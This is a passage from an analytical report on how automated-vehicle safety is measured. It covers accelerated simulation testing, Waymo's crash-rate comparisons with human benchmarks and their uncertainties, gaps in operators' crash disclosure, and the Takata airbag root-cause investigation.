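Importance sampling becomes very inefficient when engineers change the behaviour of many vehicles at once, because the weights of all those decisions multiply. Feng and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by changing only a few decisions. On their simulated highway, each driver chose a manoeuvre once a second, with probabilities taken from recorded driving in Michigan. At each step, the researchers multiplied the natural probability of every manoeuvre by its estimated chance of causing a crash. If any manoeuvre was dangerous enough, they changed the probabilities for only the most threatening vehicle. This altered less than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

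In simulated natural traffic, one simple driving model crashed about once per 513,000 miles and a second about once per 1.54 million miles. In the altered traffic, the second model crashed about once every 22 runs of 400 metres. After weighting, the rates for all five types of crash matched those from plain simulation within the margin of error.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the dangerous manoeuvres. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, failed because dangerous moments were too rare for the network to learn from, a problem known as the curse of rarity. The team therefore removed the uninformative moments from the training data, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and joined up the rest.

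The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, first driving model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, highway, second driving model | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
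| 2023, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 2023, real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the last two rows, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, around two test tracks in Michigan. The tests included the car's actual steering, braking and computing delays, but the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the car's sensors had no real vehicles to detect. The researchers couldn't check the answer on the track, because that would have meant driving the 25 million plain runs.

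The same paper gives a real example of a bad *q*. In one version of the training, the neural network generated its own training data as it learned. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting traffic produced too low an estimate of the tested car's crash rate. Feng and colleagues could detect this because they had also simulated 234 million plain runs. An engineer who uses importance sampling because plain runs require too much computing could not make that comparison.

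In both studies, the accelerated tests reproduced the crash rate of the plain simulation, but this does not show that the plain simulation's crash rate was right. In 2021 the researchers checked that its speeds and gaps between vehicles resembled those in the recordings, which all came from dry highways in daylight. In 2023 they noted that they had mainly modelled moving vehicles and road layouts, and that modelling other factors, such as weather, would need more data.

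### Rebuilding fatal crashes

Developers can also simulate how the ADS would have driven in past fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal collisions recorded in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know what the work was for, reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records. The Waymo researchers used the 72 crashes that met their criteria, including a speed limit of 45 mph or less and an up-to-date map of the road.

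The researchers adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, if the Waymo software replaced a speeding human driver a few seconds before impact, it would keep to the speed limit, arrive late and miss the other vehicle. They started the simulated Waymo car far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, then let the software drive. The other driver in the simulation took no evasive action, even if the real one had.

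Scanlon and colleagues ran 91 simulations, each replacing one driver with the Waymo software. In 52 of them, the software replaced the initiator, who had made the first unexpected move, and they report that it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, avoiding 82% of the crashes and making another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

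The perfect score for initiators is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Software that stops at red lights won't repeat a crash caused by a driver who ran one. A collection of human crashes also excludes mistakes that only a driverless car would make, such as misreading a construction zone. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of such situations, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

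The responder results are more informative, but many of the original drivers were impaired, so matching them is a low standard. In their later study, Scanlon and colleagues replaced them with a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. This model, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), is more consistent than any human. The comparison covered 16 cases in which the Waymo software had needed to take urgent action.

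| Outcome in 16 conflicts | Waymo software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. The injury result is more striking, since the Waymo software left less than half as much injury risk as the model did. The comparison also tests only emergency reactions, because the modelled human approached each conflict at the speed the Waymo car had chosen and so benefited from the car's cautious driving up to that point.

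In all of this work, Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator. Scanlon and colleagues say their Chandler results are not a comprehensive estimate of safety. They simulated only one version of most crashes, although police records often leave speeds and positions uncertain. All the crashes happened on dry roads.

### Generated worlds

Newer simulators are meant to solve the replay problem by producing sensor data for places the logged car never went. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, builds a three-dimensional scene from recorded images and renders it from other positions. Waymo (2026) says that the rendered images degrade when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the original cameras didn't capture every part of the scene.

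Waymo's alternative, announced in February 2026, is the Waymo World Model, a generative model that invents plausible detail. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce matching lidar data. Engineers can control a scene by steering the simulated car, rearranging the road and traffic, or typing a description. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a driver going the wrong way.

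Another example was a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. In April a Waymo car drove into real floodwater, which led to the recall described earlier. Waymo didn't say in the announcement whether it had used such scenes to test how its software judges depth. A scene can look convincing and still be a poor test if the water has the wrong depth or reflects the lidar incorrectly. Waymo also gave no figures there on whether the software behaves the same in generated scenes as in real ones.

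Generating a scene also doesn't show how often it occurs on real roads. An engineer who types "flooded street" has chosen *q* but doesn't know *p*, so a crash in the resulting scene reveals a fault but not how often it will cause failures.

Another recent generator, CrashSim, starts from real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes how it models a collision in four stages: the driver's intention, awareness of the risk, emergency response and impact. The relative lengths of these stages were closer to those in real crashes than the ones other generators produced. The researchers also compared the mix of 16 crash types with the real mix. Even a perfect match would show only the proportions of each type among crashes, and Jang found that these are different for driverless cars. The number of crashes per mile would still have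 to be measured on the road.

### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which can put an unsafe car on the road, or it can produce failures that don't happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

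A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality found that 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but most of this work covered only part of the problem. Reway and colleagues, for example, compared how well a camera-based detector worked on simulated and real footage, while Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated scenarios with a real car. Only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that even measuring several areas wouldn't show which differences between simulation and reality change the result of a test. A simulated image may look wrong to a person without affecting the software, or look realistic and still change how the software behaves.

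Published comparisons between a simulator's predicted crash rate and the same software's later crash rate on public roads are hard to find. The review left out industry reports, and operators may have made such comparisons privately.

Without that comparison, a simulated failure rate covers only the situations and sensor effects that someone has put into the simulator, so it leaves out situations nobody has seen yet. A simulation of one car would also miss a failure like the one during the San Francisco blackout, when hundreds of cars competed for the same remote agents.

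A simulator can also get the frequencies of rare behaviour wrong. Feng and colleagues took their frequencies from recordings that included about 14,000 lane changes. A reckless manoeuvre that happens once in 100,000 lane changes would have a 13% chance of appearing in that data. If it doesn't appear, a simulator that copies the recorded frequencies gives it a probability of zero. Importance sampling can't correct this, because any crash that involves the manoeuvre then has a weight of zero. By the rule of three, 14,000 lane changes without the manoeuvre are consistent with a true frequency as high as one in 4,700.

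Operators can check simulated predictions of common events against road data fairly quickly. At Waymo's 2019 rate of one contact per 130,000 miles, measuring the real rate to within 20% would take about 12.5 million miles, which 3,000 cars could drive in four weeks. Checking a predicted death rate to the same precision would take billions of road miles, the same driving that simulation was meant to replace.

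## What do the driverless miles driven so far show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes this mileage, a list of its crashes and its method for comparing them with human driving. This is the largest driverless record with a published method. The mileage is enough to measure the fleet's rate of injury crashes well and its rate of serious injuries roughly, but not quite enough to establish its death rate.

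### Observed and expected crashes

On its online Safety Impact hub, Waymo claims that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The hub also gives the number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the underlying counts.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
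|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges are exact Poisson intervals that allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the expected number as known. Chance has little effect on the human benchmark, because people drive billions of miles in these cities. The way Waymo builds that benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty.

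Results for single cities can look more certain than they are. The hub shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because Waymo had none in those cities. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence of a real reduction. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none.

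The count of three may also be slightly low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the case "unknown" until it gets the report. The June release implies one such crash in the Phoenix area. But a motorcyclist died in Tempe, part of that area, in September 2025 after running into a Waymo car. In June 2026, a fast-moving SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in nearby Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The police may have rated those injuries as less serious, or Waymo may not have had their report yet. If five more crashes were serious, the reduction would be 86% instead of 95%.

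### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, for the reason given in the first section.

The police never hear about many minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be 696 and the reduction 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons may slightly understate how well its cars perform relative to human drivers.

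Crash rates per mile also vary within a county and are usually higher in dense districts than in quiet ones. Waymo therefore divides each county into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drove there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. On 27 August 2026, a driver in Denver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo car that had also stopped. Both human drivers said the Waymo car had stopped for no apparent reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). Under Waymo's rules, a crash like this counts against its cars if anyone is hurt. The human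 benchmark also includes blameless drivers, so it treats fault the same way.

Ignoring fault avoids arguments over each crash, but Waymo still excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't list untouched vehicles. If the second car in Denver had stopped an inch short of the Waymo car, Waymo would have excluded the crash from the comparison, regardless of its cause.

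#### The San Francisco benchmark

A separate set of human crash rates helps show how much the location adjustment matters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded IIHS, reports injury-crash rates for human drivers from 2021 to 2024 in four of the same urban areas, also without freeways. The table shows vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. The last column applies Waymo's 32% correction to the IIHS rates.

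| Area | Waymo cars | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS human rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The two benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. IIHS averaged over the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Some difference is therefore reasonable, but the gap matters because San Francisco supplies more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's expected total.

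With the corrected IIHS rates, the expected number of injury crashes in these four areas falls from 968 to 549, and the reduction falls from 82% to about two-thirds. The two-thirds figure is probably too low, because it compares city-centre driving with an average that includes suburbs. Even without the 32% correction, Waymo's cars would have had about half as many injury crashes as human drivers. The size of the improvement depends a good deal on the benchmark, but it is hard to find a reasonable benchmark that shows no improvement.

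### Which crashes have become rarer

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of injury crash much better than others.

| Kind of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
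| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the expected total but 48% of Waymo's. In most of them, someone else probably ran into the Waymo car. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance. Still, if sudden stops by driverless cars were causing many extra rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars should be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, and the estimate is that they are hit less often.

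The seven pedestrian crashes presumably include one in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Teoh and colleagues describe the child's injuries as minor.

Jang's comparison of crash types, discussed earlier, is consistent with these results for turning and single-vehicle crashes, and it includes every company that files federal reports. The preprint, dated November 2026, lists no institution for its author. The result for rear-end crashes holds when Jang leaves Waymo out, although the range becomes very wide. The result for turning crashes is less certain, because one version of the comparison showed no reduction when Jang set aside the language model's labels and counted every crash in which either vehicle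 was turning left or making a U-turn. Jang's method compares only the mix of crashes, so it can't show that any kind has become rarer per mile.

### Other studies of the same fleet

Waymo's hub extends a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. The study found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), with the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The hub now covers almost five times that distance, and the result has hardly changed. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, who says the consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

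Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and reviewers can check their method but not the company's mileage logs. The IIHS study is more independent, although it also had to use Waymo's mileage. To account for the difference in crash reporting, Teoh and colleagues removed trivial crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read hundreds of federal crash reports and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each incident to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree.

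Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% range of 60% to 75% for the reduction. Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes, 81% fewer than the roughly 75 that human drivers would have had.

The results varied by city. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and because this estimate is based on 25 crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is wide, from about 4% to 58%. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there, far too few to draw a conclusion. The study also found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but there were only three such crashes.

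The test of what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against notes of police involvement in the federal data. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those judged too minor. Teoh and colleagues took this to mean that their count of driverless crashes is, if anything, too high. But minor crashes are so numerous that applying the three percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, compared with their count of 64. That would make the reduction 59%. Police may also be more likely to come when a car has no driver, so 59% could be too low.

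Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives the counts behind the percentages reported earlier. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 over the same distance. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 77% to 95% for property damage and from 71% to 99% for bodily injury.

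These claims complement crash counts because a third party normally claims against the driver it holds responsible, so they come closer to measuring crashes that the driverless car caused. Because Waymo was involved, the evidence is not fully independent. Waymo's hub still lists the study as under peer review.

### Has Waymo's fleet killed fewer people?

The RAND study used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 3.0 deaths over 271.3 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have a 5.2% chance of having none. So even if Waymo's cars had no deaths over that distance, that would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human one.

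Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026 and reported that the Waymo car was not considered at fault in any of them.

- **San Francisco, 19 January 2025.** A Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. Police arrested the Tesla's driver, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents.
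- **Tempe, Arizona, 14 September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car. Waymo said its car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled (Boing Boing (2025) repeats the account from local television).
- **Dallas, August 2026.** Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car, as described in Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

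The Dallas collision happened after June and outside the hub's five areas, which leaves two fatal collisions in the 271.3 million miles. As with other crashes, these should be compared with the number of vehicles involved, not the number of deaths. A benchmark for city streets should also leave out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The IIHS data exclude freeways and show 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles.

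| Human benchmark | Per 100 million miles | Expected over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, whole US, 2013 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, whole US, 2024 | 1.69 | 4.6 |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, four urban areas without freeways, 2021–2024 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Waymo's cars had two fatal collisions where human drivers would have had six. That is a reduction of 67%, but the 95% range runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. The 95% upper confidence bound is 2.3 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, slightly above the benchmark of 2.2. Another 14 million miles without a fatal collision, which the fleet drives in about four weeks, would have brought the bound below the benchmark. The Dallas collision raised the count to three, so Waymo now needs about 350 million miles in total for the bound to fall below it.

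The urban benchmark of 2.2 may be too high for Waymo's routes, because fewer people die on slow streets. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A lower benchmark would make two collisions a less impressive result.

Leaving out all of these deaths because the Waymo cars apparently caused none of them would mean leaving blameless drivers out of the human benchmark too. If we assume, for illustration, that half the human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes had a driver who was at fault, the benchmark would be 1.1 such vehicles per 100 million miles, or 3.0 expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A count of zero would then be just at the edge of 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, the same threshold the simple calculation started from.

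Waymo doesn't claim a reduction in deaths. It says on its hub that the fleet hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries. The combined result makes a reduction in deaths likely, but that conclusion relies on inferring deaths from injuries, which has the weaknesses described in an earlier section.

### Objections and replies

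Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and it can keep them out of bad weather or off difficult roads. The benchmark partly accounts for this by matching county, road type and small map areas, but it doesn't adjust for weather or time of day. Leaving out time of day probably makes Waymo look worse, because human crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The comparison covers only places that Waymo judged its cars ready for, and none of those cities gets much snow.

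In the insurance study, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This addresses some critics' objection that Waymo's results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, because they compare new cars full of sensors with an average fleet of older ones (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026)). By Waymo's own estimate, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and those are about a quarter of all crashes, so it could reduce total crashes by roughly an eighth.

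The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or asleep. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a fair account of how people drive, but say beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Driverless cars sometimes crash with nobody inside to be hurt, which can lower the number of injury crashes. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the crashes of empty cars had involved injuries at the same rate as those of occupied cars, the total number of injury crashes would have been about 39% higher. The same increase in Waymo's latest figures would cut the reduction in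 injury crashes from 82% to 75%. According to the hub, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deploy are also down by 82%.

Empty miles also make the crash rate per mile driven lower than the rate per mile of passenger travel. If 40% of a fleet's miles are empty, each passenger mile takes 1.67 miles of driving, so an 82% reduction in the crash rate per mile driven becomes a 70% reduction per mile of passenger travel. Taxis with human drivers also travel without passengers, but private cars always carry at least a driver.

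#### Can outsiders check the data?

Waymo supplies both the crash data and the mileage. Federal rules require it to report the crashes, NHTSA can investigate omissions, and the hub lists the report number of every crash so that others can repeat the count. Waymo reports the mileage voluntarily, and nobody outside the company checks it. A modest error in the mileage wouldn't change the results much. If the true distance were 10% shorter, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80%.

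There is more reason to doubt the written descriptions of crashes. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party. A language model given only the operators' descriptions identified this in seven of them. Many descriptions also omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report, such as that police attended or an airbag deployed. These omissions could bias the IIHS study, which relied on the descriptions to judge severity. Waymo's hub should be less affected because it mostly uses the separate fields for injuries and airbags.

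#### Freeways and new software

The hub's comparison covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare. The published record therefore provides no evidence of how safe the cars are at freeway speeds. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a series of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

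Waymo also pools data from several years of different software versions, so good results from old versions could hide bad results from a new one. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions of safety technology, even across manufacturers, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. That last argument was stronger when the fleet was small. Subtracting the hub's March 2026 figures from its June figures gives the results for the newest three months alone.

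| | To March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 220.6 million | 50.7 million |
| Injury crashes | 156 | 27 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Serious-injury or fatal crashes | 3 | 0 |

Human drivers would have had about 200 injury crashes over those 50.7 million miles, so the driverless cars had about 87% fewer that quarter, with a range of 80% to 91%. Late corrections to old reports could shift these counts slightly. The newest software on the road in that period was not noticeably worse than earlier versions, and its apparent improvement could be chance.

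With a fleet this size, Waymo can also detect a bad software release faster than its reply implies. The fleet drives about 17 million miles a month and has about 11 injury crashes, counting every alleged injury. If a release doubled that rate, there would be about 23, and the increase would usually be clear within a month. A doubling in serious injuries would take longer to detect, because the expected number would rise only from 0.2 a month to 0.4.

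#### Harms without a crash

The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, describes Waymo cars blocking traffic and hindering emergency services. In Infobae's report, Koopman makes the related criticism that safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down edge cases and traffic jams. A car that delays an ambulance for three minutes may do more harm than one that dents a bumper, but the delay doesn't count toward the crash rate. The crash rate also excludes the car that passed the school bus in Austin and the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout.

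Waymo's reply covers only part of this. The comparison counts a crash if another vehicle hits a Waymo car that has stopped in the road, but it leaves out delays and traffic violations. To include them, researchers would need to know how often human drivers cause delays and break traffic laws, and no state keeps such a record. So even if Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injuries per mile, they may still create new problems for everyone else on the street.

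### What other operators disclose

In the United States, nearly all public information about other operators' crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The resulting database is hard to use. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates as new records and two firms sometimes reported the same crash. A quarter of those incidents were off public roads, involved a car under manual control or weren't really crashes.

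Raw totals from this database can mislead. Infobae reports that Waymo had 797 federally reported crashes in six months, which sounds alarming beside a claim of 82% fewer injuries. Minor collisions explain much of the difference. According to the hub, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for property damage, which should reduce trivial reports but makes counts from before and after the change hard to compare.

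The order doesn't cover mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without it. For example, driverless cars from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly reportable to the police. That would match the average human rate in the study if the cars had driven 10 million miles, but it would be five times that rate if they had driven 2 million. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

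Amazon's Zoox had ten possibly reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, all apparently with a person on board to supervise. The California test mileage described earlier was also supervised, so a crash rate based on it would be a poor guide to how Zoox's cars perform without a driver. Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025, after the IIHS sample ends. It publishes crash figures for its driver-assistance system, but a human supervises that driving. As of July 2026, IIHS knew of no company except Waymo that released its driverless mileage.

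The largest Chinese operators, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, announce how far their fleets have driven, but the US order doesn't apply to crashes on Chinese streets, and there appears to be no comparable public list of those crashes. Without a complete crash count, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the mileage. Even with one, comparing these fleets with human drivers would require a human benchmark from the same cities.

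Teoh and colleagues propose that the US regulator, NHTSA, require each company to report its miles by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving. They also want the agency to mark one definitive record per crash and use the injury scale that police already use. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for every operator without reading each report by hand, a task that Teoh and colleagues say will become unworkable as fleets grow.

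## Why is retraining not the same as finding the root cause?

When a learned driving system fails, developers often collect examples of the situation, train the network on them and check that the failure has gone. This can make the car safer without anyone learning why the system failed or where else the same fault could cause trouble. Engineers dealing with a mechanical part that keeps failing can often take failed units apart, work out what caused the failure and predict which other units are at risk.

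### The airbags that burst

In 2000 Takata, a Japanese maker of car parts, began producing airbag inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. An inflator is a small steel canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the airbag with gas in less than a tenth of a second. Some of Takata's inflators burst instead and fired pieces of steel at the people in the car. By September 2024, Claims Journal reported, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and carmakers had recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide. NHTSA describes the recalls as the largest and most complex in US history.

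Takata learned of one airbag inflator rupture in 2003 and another in 2005. It decided that someone had put too much propellant in the first inflator. It had only a few photographs of the second, and tentatively called that rupture an anomaly too. More inflators burst from 2007 onwards. Takata's US subsidiary later gave the regulator a history of the investigation (TK Holdings, 2016). It describes a series of theories, each of which failed to explain at least one rupture.

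| Recall | Suspected cause | Rupture that didn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Propellant got damp in the factory | 2009, inflators outside the recalled batches |
| 2010 | One press had squeezed the propellant too lightly | 2011, an inflator outside the recalled batches |
| 2011 | Factory records had mixed up propellant from different presses | 2012, an inflator with propellant from another press |
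| 2013 | A press let poor propellant through, or workers left propellant in damp air over weekends | August 2013, an inflator in Florida outside all earlier recalls |

The early theories were partly right. *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, a propellant chemist's 2016 review for the regulator, distinguishes two groups of bad inflators. Takata had made one group badly and the other apparently as intended, but the second group became dangerous only after years in a car. The two faults produced the same failure, and the factory fault hid the ageing fault.

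The ageing fault works in four steps:

1. The seals let humid air seep into the inflator over several years.
2. A second propellant, which helps to start the burn, absorbs most of the moisture at first. When the car heats up in the sun, it gives some of the moisture back.
3. The main propellant becomes damp. As the temperature rises and falls each day, small crystals in it merge into larger ones and leave connected pores between them.
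4. In a crash, hot gas enters the pores, and the propellant burns throughout instead of layer by layer. The pressure, which normally peaks at about 40 megapascals, jumps to 80 or 100, and the steel case breaks.

Ordinary rocket physics explains why the last step is so violent. A propellant's surface burns at a rate

*r* = *aP*ⁿ

where *P* is the pressure and *a* and *n* are constants for that propellant. Gas escapes through the vents at a rate roughly proportional to *P*. If we set the gas produced equal to the gas escaping, the pressure settles at a level proportional to the burning area raised to the power 1/(1 − *n*). Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016) gives an *n* of about 0.5 for new propellant near the normal peak pressure, so doubling the burning area would quadruple the pressure. Damaged propellant can behave as if *n* were 0.8, and the same doubling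 would then multiply the pressure by 32. The case breaks long before that.

### Testing the explanation

Several laboratories tested each step separately. According to Blomquist, investigators had fired more than 220,000 inflators and taken apart more than 27,000. They also reproduced the damage by dampening fresh propellant and cycling it between just above freezing and 70 to 90°C, which created the same kind of pores. Heat alone tended to dry the propellant and did not cause this damage. The industry's standard ageing tests had missed the fault because their hot phase dried the propellant and their cold phase drew in air with almost no moisture in it.

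Orbital ATK, a rocket maker hired by ten car companies, spent 13 months ruling out alternative causes. It listed more than 50 possible causes and contributors and recorded the evidence for and against each. For example, the evidence against a weak steel case was that every rupture showed a runaway rise in pressure, which a weak case can't produce. Some inflators seemed to have burst at pressures they should have withstood, which suggested a weak case, but those low readings probably came from instruments too slow to catch the peak.

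The investigators could then predict when inflators would become dangerous. Exponent, an engineering firm working for Honda, built a computer model of the moisture, the crystal growth and the burning, and used laboratory firings to set the level of damage at which ruptures become possible. In the model, one passenger inflator reached that level after 8.3 years in Miami and 9.0 in Houston. In records from that hot, humid region, ruptures of this design first appeared in year 9. Exponent was checking the model against ruptures that had already happened, so this was weaker evidence than a successful forecast. But the model also gave 14.5 years for Detroit and 19.1 for Denver, so the regulator could see where replacement was most urgent.

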